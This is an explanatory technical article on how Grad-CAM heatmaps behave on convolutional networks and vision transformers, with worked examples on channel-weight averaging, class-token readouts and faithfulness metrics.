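# Grad-CAM on convolutional networks and vision transformers

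## What Grad-CAM computes and how the models differ

Grad-CAM, short for Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, is a method for explaining the output of an image classifier. Given an image and a class, such as "tiger cat", it produces a heatmap whose bright areas are supposed to mark the parts of the image that raised the classifier's score for that class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for convolutional neural networks, then the standard image models. Researchers now also apply it to vision transformers, which process images quite differently, but they disagree about whether the heatmaps are still meaningful. A common view is that Grad-CAM works on transformers that build a hierarchy of maps, such as Swin, and fails on those that keep one flat grid, such as ViT.

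### From class score to heatmap

An image classifier is a chain of layers, each of which turns one array of numbers into another. Many of these arrays are feature maps, which are sets of grids with one grid per channel. Each cell in a grid corresponds to a region of the image. A channel is one feature that the layer computes at every position. For example, a channel might have high values wherever there is striped fur and values near zero elsewhere, though real channels are rarely so easy to name. These values are called the layer's activations.

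The network finally outputs one number per class, called the class score or logit. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Grad-CAM uses the class score from before the softmax.

Grad-CAM also uses gradients. The gradient of a class score with respect to one cell of a feature map is the rate at which the score would change if that cell's value rose slightly and the rest of the map stayed the same. If the gradient is 0.3, raising the cell by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.003. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for every cell. Grad-CAM then averages the gradients in each channel over all positions, which leaves one number per channel. This operation is called global average pooling, and many networks apply it to their activations just before classification.

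The method has three steps. It starts by averaging the gradient of the class score over all positions, which gives each channel *k* a single weight for class *c*:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,\,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $y^c$ is the class score, $A_{ij}^k$ is the activation of channel *k* at row *i* and column *j*, and *Z* is the number of cells. Next it adds up the channels with those weights. Finally it sets every negative cell to zero, an operation with the name ReLU, and enlarges the result to the size of the image by smooth interpolation:

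$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In a made-up example, a feature map has four cells and two channels, one for fur and one for grass, and the class is "cat". The gradients for the fur channel are 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, which average to 0.2, and those for the grass channel are all −0.1.

| Cell | Fur channel | Grass channel | 0.2 × fur − 0.1 × grass | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
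| Top left | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative cells because these probably belong to other classes in the image. They found that without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and located objects less well.

The averaging in the first step can discard information about where a channel matters. The fur channel's gradient was three times as large in the top left cell as in the top right, but the heatmap doesn't show this difference, because the gradients supply only one number per channel and all the information about position comes from the activations. The heatmap is therefore informative only if each cell still describes its own region of the image and each channel matters to the class in roughly the same way wherever it is active.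 If a channel raised the score on the left of the image and lowered it by as much on the right, its weight would be zero and it would vanish from the map. The averaging loses nothing in networks that pool their last feature map and apply one linear layer. In other networks it is an approximation, and its accuracy depends on the readout, the computation that leads from the last feature map to the class score.

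The user also has to choose a target layer, whose activations and gradients go into the formula. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as a compromise, because deeper layers represent more abstract things, such as parts of objects, but the fully connected layers that follow the convolutions in many networks discard position. Their heatmaps for a ResNet (a very deep convolutional network) became much less specific to each class when they moved the target layer back towards the input.

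### How the two kinds of model treat position

A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often three cells by three, across its input and computes one output value at each position. Each value depends only on the cells under the filter, and the filter's weights are the same at every position. If an object moves to the right in the image, its pattern of activations therefore moves to the right in the feature map. Some layers skip positions, which makes the map smaller. Each layer slightly widens the area of the image that a cell depends on, so a cell deep in the network depends on a wide area. The map still keeps the image's layout, so its top left corresponds to the top left of the image.

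*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which adapts a model built for text with as few changes as possible. The most relevant version here is ViT-B/16, the "Base" size with patches of 16 × 16 pixels. It cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch holds 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colours), and a learned linear projection turns them into a vector, the patch token. The model then adds to each token a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the sequence.

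ViT needs position embeddings because the rest of the network has no built-in information about where each patch is. Before training, the embeddings contain no information about rows and columns, so the model must learn every spatial relation from data. Position affects ViT's accuracy, but less than one might expect. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues left the embeddings out and gave ViT-B/16 an unordered bag of patches, its accuracy on an ImageNet test with five training examples per class was 61.4%, compared with 64.2% with ordinary embeddings.

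The tokens then pass through 12 identical blocks, and in each block self-attention mixes them. For every token the layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query with the key of every token in the image, scales the results and puts them through a softmax, which yields a set of weights that add up to 1. In matrix form the weights are

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)$$

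where $D_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. (This *A* is a table of token-to-token weights and has nothing to do with the activations $A^k$ above.) The output for each token is the average of all the values under its weights. A token for a patch on a dog's ear might put half its weight on itself, a third on a distant patch that shows the muzzle, and spread the remainder over the background. ViT-B/16 runs 12 such computations, or heads, side by side in each block. It adds their combined result to the token's previous vector, so the old content stays in the sum, and then processes each token separately with a small network.

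In a convolution, only neighbouring cells can influence one another directly, whereas self-attention allows any patch to affect the token of any other patch from the first block onward. ViT is considered a flat transformer because its number of tokens never changes.

ViT-B/16 adds a class token, a learned vector tied to no patch, to the start of the sequence of patch tokens. It takes part in self-attention like the others, and after the last block the classifier uses only the class token. ResNet instead pools the whole last feature map. The class token comes from text models, and a flat transformer can do without it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also built a ViT that averages its patch tokens and feeds the average to a linear classifier, and it worked about as well once they adjusted the learning rate.

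To apply Grad-CAM to such a model, a user removes the class token, arranges the 196 patch tokens back into a 14 by 14 grid, and treats the 768 entries of each vector as channels. The formula then runs, but that does not show that its result means the same thing as it does for a convolutional network. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that the reshaping is for display and does not imply that the transformer represents space internally.

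### Which grid is coarser

Hierarchical transformers shrink the feature grid in stages, as convolutional networks do. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents Swin, a model designed as a general replacement for convolutional networks. Swin merges neighbouring patches in stages until its feature maps match those of ResNet in size. The following comparison with the 50-layer ResNet-50 is for a 224-pixel image.

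| Model | Type | Grid through the network | Last grid | Cells | Pixels per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 56, 28, 14, 7 | 7 × 7 | 49 | 32 × 32 |
| Swin | Hierarchical transformer | 56, 28, 14, 7 | 7 × 7 | 49 | 32 × 32 |
| ViT-B/16 | Flat transformer | 14 throughout | 14 × 14 | 196 | 16 × 16 |

The flat grid of ViT-B/16 has four times as many cells as the other two grids and is as fine as the last convolutional map of VGG-16, an older network on which Selvaraju and colleagues did much of their original testing. So if Grad-CAM does fail on ViT-B/16, the coarseness of the grid cannot be the reason.

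Some of the confusion may come from the Swin paper, where Liu and colleagues criticise earlier vision transformers for producing "feature maps of a single low resolution". They were referring to tasks such as outlining objects pixel by pixel, where Swin's early 56 by 56 grid helps. Grad-CAM users normally take the last grid, which is finer in ViT, although a finer grid is of little use if its tokens no longer represent their own patches.

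### Two things a heatmap can get right

Localisation is how well a heatmap coincides with the object or lesion that people have marked. Faithfulness is how well it identifies the pixels that the model's output depends on. The two measures give different results whenever a model relies on something other than the object. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises the car partly from the road, a correct explanation should highlight the road, which will lower its localisation score.

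In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search. It did worse than expected on new pictures, and the heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and the network had learned to sort by gender. A heatmap that highlighted the stethoscope would have looked more sensible and hidden the problem. After the team balanced the training set, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

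Two common scores measure localisation. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Bargal and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Pointing Game, which counts a hit when the highest point of the heatmap falls inside the object's marked region, and reports the share of hits. In the four-cell example above, suppose the cat fills exactly the top left quarter of the image. The peak of 0.8 is there, so the heatmap scores a hit, and it would still do so if the other three cells were all 0.7.

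The Pointing Game is easier when objects are large. Zhang and colleagues included a baseline that always points at the centre of the image, without using a heatmap. It scored 69.5% on the photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard test set, and 42.6% on a harder subset with smaller objects and at least one distracting category. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. A random point hits the object's bounding box 61% of the time on those pictures, so a Pointing Game score of 0.65 is barely better than chance.

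The Energy-Based Pointing Game measures the share of the heatmap's total intensity that falls inside the object. The four-cell heatmap has a total of 1.1, of which 0.8 lies on the cat, so it scores 0.73. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced the measure in *Score-CAM* using bounding boxes and said that exact outlines would be more accurate. Nishankar and colleagues use exact outlines, and the term refers to that version from here on. On their pictures, a random heatmap scores 0.18, the average share of the image that the object covers, so there is far more room between chance and a perfect score.

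The usual scores for faithfulness are deletion and insertion, both from Petsiuk and colleagues. Deletion removes pixels from the image, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and records the probability of the class after each removal. If the highest-ranked pixels are the ones the model depends on, the probability drops early. Deletion AUC is the area under this probability curve, and lower is better. Suppose the probability of "cat" starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 as the four quarters of the image are removed, giving an area of 0.25. A heatmap that ranked the quarters in the opposite order might produce 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, with an area of 0.70.

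Insertion instead starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels, highest-ranked first. A good heatmap makes the probability climb early, so a higher area under the curve is better. If the probability for the cat is 0.2 on the blurred image and 0.7, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.9 after each successive quarter of the pixels is restored, the area is 0.75.

Neither score needs human annotation, but both depend on what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted pixels to a constant value rather than blurring them, because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred image rather than a blank one, because an oval patch of restored pixels on a blank background might be mistaken for a balloon. Other reasonable choices would give different scores. With the choices they made, Grad-CAM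 scored 0.123 for deletion and 0.677 for insertion on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a convolutional network of the kind it was designed for. Their own method, RISE, which masks the image at random thousands of times and records the output, was more faithful by both measures, scoring 0.108 and 0.727.

### The claim

Wall and colleagues argue that applying Grad-CAM to vision transformers (ViTs) involves a "fundamental mismatch", because the method relies on the hierarchical, spatially structured nature of convolutional feature maps, while ViTs produce tokens that exchange information through self-attention. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, argue that Swin, although a transformer, is compatible with Grad-CAM because of its "spatial feature-map hierarchy".

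The claim to be tested is that Grad-CAM suits hierarchical feature maps and fails on flat patch grids. Comparing Swin with ViT-B/16 cannot settle this, because the models also differ in how they compute the class score. Swin pools its last feature map, while ViT-B/16 uses a class token, so a difference between their heatmaps could come from the hierarchy, the class-score computation or both.

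## ResNet and VGG: when the Grad-CAM weights are exact

Grad-CAM's channel weights are exact for ResNet, which pools its last feature map and applies one linear layer. They are approximate for VGG, which feeds the map into three fully connected layers with separate weights for every position.

### Class Activation Mapping

Grad-CAM generalises an earlier method, Class Activation Mapping (CAM), from *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015). CAM works only on networks with a pooled readout like ResNet's, where the score for class *c* is

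$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,\,j} A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

where $w_k^c$ is the weight that the classifier has learned for channel *k* and class *c*. The formula contains only sums and constant factors, so the order of the sums makes no difference. Adding up the channels first, at each position, gives the same score:

$$y^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,\,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The bracket now holds one number per position, and CAM displays these numbers as a heatmap. Dividing each number by *Z* gives that position's exact share of the class score.

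Many classifiers also add a constant, the bias, to each class score. The bias isn't part of any position's share, so the shares add up to the score minus the bias. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy.

Take a feature map with two channels and four cells:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

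The classifier's weights are 1 and −1. The channels average 1 and 0.5, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The CAM heatmap is

$$A^1 - A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & -2\end{pmatrix}$$

It sums to 2, which is four times the score because there are four cells. The top left cell contributed 1 to the score and the bottom right cell took away 0.5.

### The same weights from gradients

Grad-CAM doesn't read the classifier's weights, but on a pooled network it recovers them. Raising one cell of channel *k* by a small amount raises the channel's average by 1/*Z* of that amount, and the score changes by $w_k^c$ times as much. The gradient is therefore $w_k^c/Z$ at every position. Averaging identical numbers changes nothing, so

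$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

Selvaraju and colleagues proved this equivalence in the original paper. Rescaling the heatmap for display removes the factor 1/*Z*. In the example, Grad-CAM's weights are 0.25 and −0.25, and its map before the ReLU has 1 in the top left and −0.5 in the bottom right. These two map values sum to the score of 0.5.

The ReLU then sets the −0.5 to zero. The remaining map sums to 1, twice the score, and a user can see what counted against the class only in the map before the ReLU. The equivalence holds only at the last feature map, because an earlier target layer has further nonlinear layers between it and the pooling. The shares belong to grid cells that each depend on a wide area of the image, so stretching the grid over the image doesn't give exact shares for pixels.

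### What averaging loses in VGG

To use CAM on VGG, Zhou and colleagues had to replace everything after the last convolutional layer with a new convolutional layer, pooling and a single linear layer, then train the result further on 1.3 million images. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted a method that didn't require such changes. Grad-CAM runs on unmodified VGG because any differentiable readout has gradients, but unlike in the rebuilt network, these gradients differ from one position to the next.

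A fully connected layer can learn that fur in the middle of the picture counts towards "cat" and fur at the edge counts against it. Suppose a feature map has one channel and two cells with activations 3 and 1, and a single fully connected layer multiplies them by 1 and −1. The score is 3 − 1 = 2. The gradients are also 1 and −1, so their average, which Grad-CAM uses as the channel's weight, is 0. The heatmap is blank, although the whole score came from that channel.

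Averaging can also highlight a cell that had no influence on the score. With weights of 1 and 0, the score is 3 and comes entirely from the first cell. The average gradient is 0.5, so the map shows 1.5 for the first cell and 0.5 for the second.

### The original tests

Much of the original paper's evidence for Grad-CAM comes from VGG-16, where the weights are approximate. The localisation test of the 2015 ImageNet challenge (ILSVRC-15) requires a method to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the heatmap cells above 15% of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. The table gives the share of images with errors, counting only the network's top prediction.

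| Method | Network | Localisation error | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | VGG-16 | 61.12% | 30.38% |
| CAM | VGG-16 rebuilt with pooling | 57.20% | 33.40% |
| Grad-CAM | VGG-16 | 56.51% | 30.38% |

Grad-CAM's small lead over CAM comes from the classifier. A wrong class counts as a localisation error even if the box is right, and CAM's rebuilt network misclassified more images. After subtracting the classification errors, the class was right but the box wrong in 26.1% of images for Grad-CAM and 23.8% for CAM, or about 38% and 36% of the correctly classified images. CAM also did better when the test allowed five predictions per image, with an error of 45.14% against 46.41%. The two teams used different thresholds for their boxes, so a gap this small is weak evidence about the heatmaps. The test did show that Grad-CAM could locate objects about as well as CAM without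 a rebuilt network, and better than plain gradients.

Exact weights don't guarantee good bounding boxes either. GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, pools its last map, which has 7 by 7 cells. When Zhou and colleagues removed some of its later layers to get a 14 by 14 map, classification error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%, but localisation error fell from 60.09% to 56.40%. Both versions used a pooled readout, and they attributed the improvement to the finer grid.

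Selvaraju and colleagues tested the heatmaps' faithfulness by covering patches of the image and recording how much the class score changed. Over 2,510 photographs, the heatmaps agreed only weakly with these changes, with a rank correlation of 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The paper's two human studies used a sharpened version, Guided Grad-CAM. It multiplies the Grad-CAM heatmap by the output of Guided Backpropagation, which computes gradients for individual pixels and discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass. In one study, 43 online workers looked at visualisations of photographs that contained two kinds of object and said which kind each visualisation depicted. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation alone.

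In the other study, 54 workers compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, on images that both had classified correctly. They rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to 2, where 2 meant that VGG-16 seemed clearly more reliable. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. So the heatmaps helped people tell classes apart and, to a lesser degree, recognise the better network. Neither study checked whether the highlighted regions had produced the score.

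### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned. They took Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back to the input. If the heatmap stayed the same, it could not be explaining anything the network had learned. They also trained small networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared the heatmaps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

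Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed because their maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps looked almost the same even when every weight was random. This weakens the human studies, since the workers had judged the two networks using these kinds of map.

Whether Grad-CAM passes the test also depends on how one measures change. By the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two images look, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed. One likely reason is that randomising the last layer of a pooled network replaces the weights $w_k^c$ but leaves the activations unchanged. The new heatmap therefore combines the same channels with different weights, so places where many channels are active can remain bright.

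Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) made a more general argument of this kind in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They proved for a single neuron that inputs with large activations will probably still contribute most after the weights above them are randomised. In a ResNet-34, randomising one layer hardly changed the class scores, because skip connections carried the old signal around it, so a faithful heatmap should hardly change either. They also showed that pure noise gets an excellent score on the test, since two noisy maps never resemble each other. They therefore recommend the test as a pass-or-fail check and advise against using it to rank methods.

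The choice of task also affects the test's result. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed the test on these images. Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it to VGG-16 as a "complementary diagnostic tool" and cites the criticism. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) also compares the backward calculations behind the heatmaps. This comparison distinguished trained networks from randomised ones even where the heatmaps looked alike.

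For VGG, the larger problem is that a method can pass a test of whether it depends on the network's weights and still locate the evidence in the wrong part of the image. Grad-CAM's channel weights change whenever the network's weights do, but they are still gradients averaged over all positions.

### Multiplying position by position

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed to leave out the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

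$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

As with Grad-CAM, a ReLU then removes the negative values for display. Before the ReLU, in the example where Grad-CAM produced a blank map, HiResCAM gives 3 for the first cell and −1 for the second, which sum to the score of 2.

Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM is exact at the last convolutional layer of any network that ends in one fully connected layer. The gradient at each cell is then the fully connected layer's weight for that cell, so the products of gradient and activation add up to the score, apart from the bias. Pooling followed by a linear layer is a special case in which every cell of a channel has the same weight. ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet all end this way, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical heatmaps on them.

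The guarantee does not extend to VGG, because its three fully connected layers have ReLUs between them. Suppose two cells both have an activation of 2, and a hidden unit adds them, subtracts 3 and applies a ReLU. Its output, 1, is the class score. Both gradients are 1, so HiResCAM assigns 2 to each cell. The total, 4, exceeds the score by 3 because it omits the unit's bias of −3. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, notes that in networks with biases the gradients cannot account for the whole score unless one adds the bias contributions. Even then, it is unclear how to divide the score between these two cells, because removing either would reduce it to 0.

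HiResCAM can still avoid an obvious error on such a network. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a version of VGG-16 whose score could not depend on the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image. The last feature map had 14 rows, and they fixed all weights for the lowest nine at zero in the first fully connected layer. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the fixed weights.

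They then made two sets of 100 pictures, one of spliced photographs and one of generated images. Each picture had one animal at the top and another of the same species in the blocked strip. They measured the error as the norm of the heatmap inside the strip (the square root of the sum of its squared values) divided by the norm of the whole heatmap. A correct map scores 0%, and a uniformly bright map would score about 49%.

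| Method | Spliced photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

Score-CAM uses no gradients, but it too gives each channel a single weight for the whole map, which is the step Taimeskhanov and colleagues blame. They also proved that the problem can arise without training. In a simple network with random filters and a linear readout that doesn't use the lower half of the map, Grad-CAM's expected value in that half is positive wherever the image isn't blank, provided the network has more than 20 filters.

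HiResCAM's heatmap for the blocked network was wrong in a different way. It left the bottom 61% of the image dark, although only 24% had no effect on the score. Pixels just above the strip affected the score through cells higher up, whose receptive fields extended down to them, and the enlarged heatmap could not show this. A map can therefore mark the unused cells correctly and still mislead someone who reads it as a map of pixels.

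### The same convolutions with another readout

Draelos and Carin could not have compared their method with Grad-CAM on an ordinary ResNet, because both methods produce the same heatmap there. So they removed the pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 and connected the last feature map to the classes through one fully connected layer. They started with convolutional layers pretrained on ImageNet and trained the modified networks further on PASCAL VOC 2012, a later edition of the photograph set.

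After this change, Grad-CAM's maps no longer matched the exact ones. On the ResNet, the average distance between the two sets of maps ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance from the exact maps was 0 for every class, as the proof requires, so this experiment measures Grad-CAM's error and is not an independent test of HiResCAM.

Grad-CAM's maps were less exact than HiResCAM's but slightly better at outlining objects. Draelos and Carin measured how well each heatmap matched the object by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. On the ResNet, Grad-CAM scored 31.8% and HiResCAM 29.1%. They also showed 42 online workers pairs of heatmaps for 250 image-class combinations, without saying which method made each heatmap. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs,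 they judged Grad-CAM's highlight bigger 71% of the time and HiResCAM's 14%, though for potted plants they usually judged HiResCAM's bigger.

A user who picks a method by how its maps look, or by how well they overlap the object, could easily prefer one that wrongly shows where the score came from. The error can be serious. Draelos and Carin found chest scans where Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for a lung abnormality, while HiResCAM, on the same network and scan, highlighted the lungs.

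In these experiments, whether Grad-CAM's weights were exact depended on the readout. Zhou and colleagues gave VGG a pooled readout, which makes the weights exact, and Draelos and Carin removed the pooling from ResNet, which makes them approximate. All of these networks were convolutional, but the derivation requires only that the score be a weighted sum of the channel averages. A transformer that averages its final tokens and applies one linear layer therefore meets the condition, and a convolutional network with VGG's original readout does not.

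## ViT-B/16: what a class token does to Grad-CAM

ViT-B/16 computes the class score from its class token alone. The patch tokens output by the last block have no effect on the score, so Grad-CAM produces a blank heatmap there. Moving the target layer before the last self-attention step restores the heatmap. But in that step, each patch has its own attention weight for the class token, and Grad-CAM's averaging removes those weights from the heatmap.

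### Where the gradient stops

Each block of ViT-B/16 normalises the tokens twice, once before self-attention and once before the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each token separately. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the 768 entries of a token to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then applies a learned scale and offset to each channel.

Tokens can influence one another only in self-attention. After the last self-attention step, each token goes through the second normalisation, the MLP and a final normalisation separately, and the classifier then uses only the class token. Changing the 196 patch tokens at any point after the last self-attention step would therefore leave the class score unchanged. The score's gradient with respect to those tokens is exactly zero, so every channel weight is zero and the heatmap is blank.

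| Tensor in the last block | Gradient at the patch positions |
|---|---|
| Input to the block | Not zero |
| Output of the first normalisation | Not zero |
| Output of self-attention | Zero |
| Output of the second normalisation | Zero |
| MLP activations | Zero |
| Output of the block | Zero |

The first normalisation still receives a gradient because the last self-attention step uses its output. That step computes each patch's key and value from the patch's normalised token, so changing that token changes what the class token receives. A patch's query doesn't affect the class token here, because it only determines what that patch's token receives.

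Grad-CAM software runs without error on any of these tensors, so a user can easily pick a bad one. Wall and colleagues made heatmaps of a terrier with ViT-B/16 and found that some from the last layer were nearly blank, which they attributed to the class-token readout.

The same problem may have affected a larger comparison. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) tested 11 models on three sets of images in which people had marked the relevant region. For ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16, Cedro and Chlebus took Grad-CAM's activations and gradients from the second normalisation layer of the last block. If the marked region contains n pixels, one of their scores is the fraction of the heatmap's n brightest pixels that fall inside it. A random heatmap scores about the fraction of the image that the region covers.

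| Images | Region's share of the image | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Pretrained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 18.1% | 19.5% | 20.3% | 26.6% |
| Photographs of pets | 29.7% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 45.8% |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 1.4% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

Both ViTs classified the COVID-19 and pet images almost perfectly, but their heatmaps located the regions little better than chance. When Cedro and Chlebus shuffled the pixels of the pet photographs, the ViT heatmaps changed by 0.000 on average, compared with 0.030 for the pretrained ResNet-50.

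A zero gradient at the patch positions would explain much of this, but not all of it, because it would produce a blank heatmap and these heatmaps had some intensity. The software may have included the class token when it averaged the gradients. The class token does have a gradient at that layer, so including it would have left small weights and a faint map.

### Moving the target layer

The usual fix is to compute Grad-CAM on the output of the last block's first normalisation. Nishankar and colleagues do this for ViT-B/16 because the final patch tokens receive no gradient, and they describe it as the standard recipe in pytorch-grad-cam, a software library for these methods. With this change, Grad-CAM places 56% of its intensity inside the object's outline on their images, compared with 58% for ResNet-50 and 18% for a random heatmap, so the fix works well for localisation.

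The other common fix is to use the output of the previous block. These are the same tokens just before normalisation, and the gradient reaches them by the same route, but the heatmap can differ because tokens with large entries contribute more to it.

In this version, a patch's own gradient also contributes nothing to its brightness. Doubling every entry of a patch token leaves its normalised version the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. So the class score doesn't change, and its slope in that direction is zero. Multiplying each entry of the token by its gradient and adding up the products gives this slope. Grad-CAM still produces a map because it uses the average gradient of all the patches, but a patch's brightness comes entirely from the gradients of the other patches.

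CDAM, the method in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2023), multiplies each token that enters the last attention layer by its own gradient, much as HiResCAM does in convolutional networks. It worked far better with normalised tokens than with unnormalised ones, probably because the products for unnormalised tokens should be almost zero.

### How averaging removes the attention weights

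The first normalisation avoids that problem, but Grad-CAM still loses information there. This is easiest to see in a simplified last block with a single attention head. Let $h_i$ be token *i* after the first normalisation, and $a_i$ the attention weight that the class token gives it. Ignoring biases, self-attention passes the class token the sum

$$\sum_i a_i\,V h_i$$

where the matrix *V* turns tokens into values. If the attention weights stay fixed, the gradient of the class score at patch *i* is

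$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial h_i} = a_i\,u$$

The vector *u* is the same for every patch, because everything after the sum involves only the class token. The patch gradients therefore all point in the same direction, and their lengths are proportional to the attention weights.

The product $e_i = u \cdot h_i$ is a single number that measures how strongly the content of patch *i* favours the class, before attention. One can call it the patch's class evidence. What the patch contributes through the attention step is its evidence times its attention weight, $a_i e_i$. Grad-CAM instead averages the gradients over all patches first, which gives the channel weights $\bar{a}\,u$, where $\bar{a}$ is the average attention weight of a patch. Its heatmap is

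$$L^c_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\bar{a}\,e_i)$$

The individual weight $a_i$ has disappeared. The map shows the class evidence of each patch, multiplied by the same constant everywhere.

Suppose there are two patches with class evidence 1 and 3, and the class token gives them attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1. They contribute 0.9 and 0.3, so three quarters of the total comes from the first patch. The average attention weight is 0.5, and Grad-CAM shows 0.5 for the first patch and 1.5 for the second. It has reversed their order. It would also draw the same heatmap for any other division of the attention:

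| Attention weights | Contributions | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 1.5 |

In the last row, the class token gives no attention to the second patch, yet Grad-CAM still makes that patch the brightest. VGG has a similar problem because it uses separate weights for each position, but those weights are fixed after training, whereas ViT-B/16 computes new attention weights for each image.

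The example proves that a reversal is possible, but not that it is common. If the class token attends mostly to the patches with the strongest evidence, Grad-CAM will often rank the patches correctly and get only the proportions wrong. The good localisation score above doesn't show how common reversals are, because a heatmap can stay on the object and still rank the patches within it incorrectly.

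Grad-CAM's heatmaps for ViT-B/16 change much less when the image changes slightly than those of Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each position separately using higher derivatives. Nishankar and colleagues credit Grad-CAM's averaging for this stability, because it cancels fluctuations in the gradients.

Other methods keep the attention weights. In the two-patch example, CDAM would give 0.9 and 0.3 if the attention weights stayed fixed. *Attention Guided CAM* (2024) uses the attention matrices themselves as the feature map and takes only the class token's row, which has one entry per patch. The paper's reason is that the classifier connects only to the final class token, which holds no information about the patches' positions.

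### What the simplified block leaves out

ViT-B/16 has 12 heads in each block, and each head has its own attention weights and its own vector *u*. The contribution of a patch is then a sum over heads *m*, and Grad-CAM replaces each attention weight in it with that head's average:

$$\text{contribution: } \sum_m a_i^m e_i^m \qquad\qquad \text{Grad-CAM: } \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m \bar{a}^m e_i^m\Big)$$

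The heatmap still reflects how much attention each head gives to the patches overall, but not which patches it attends to. A head that gives nearly all its attention to the class token itself has a low average over the patches, so it contributes little to the heatmap.

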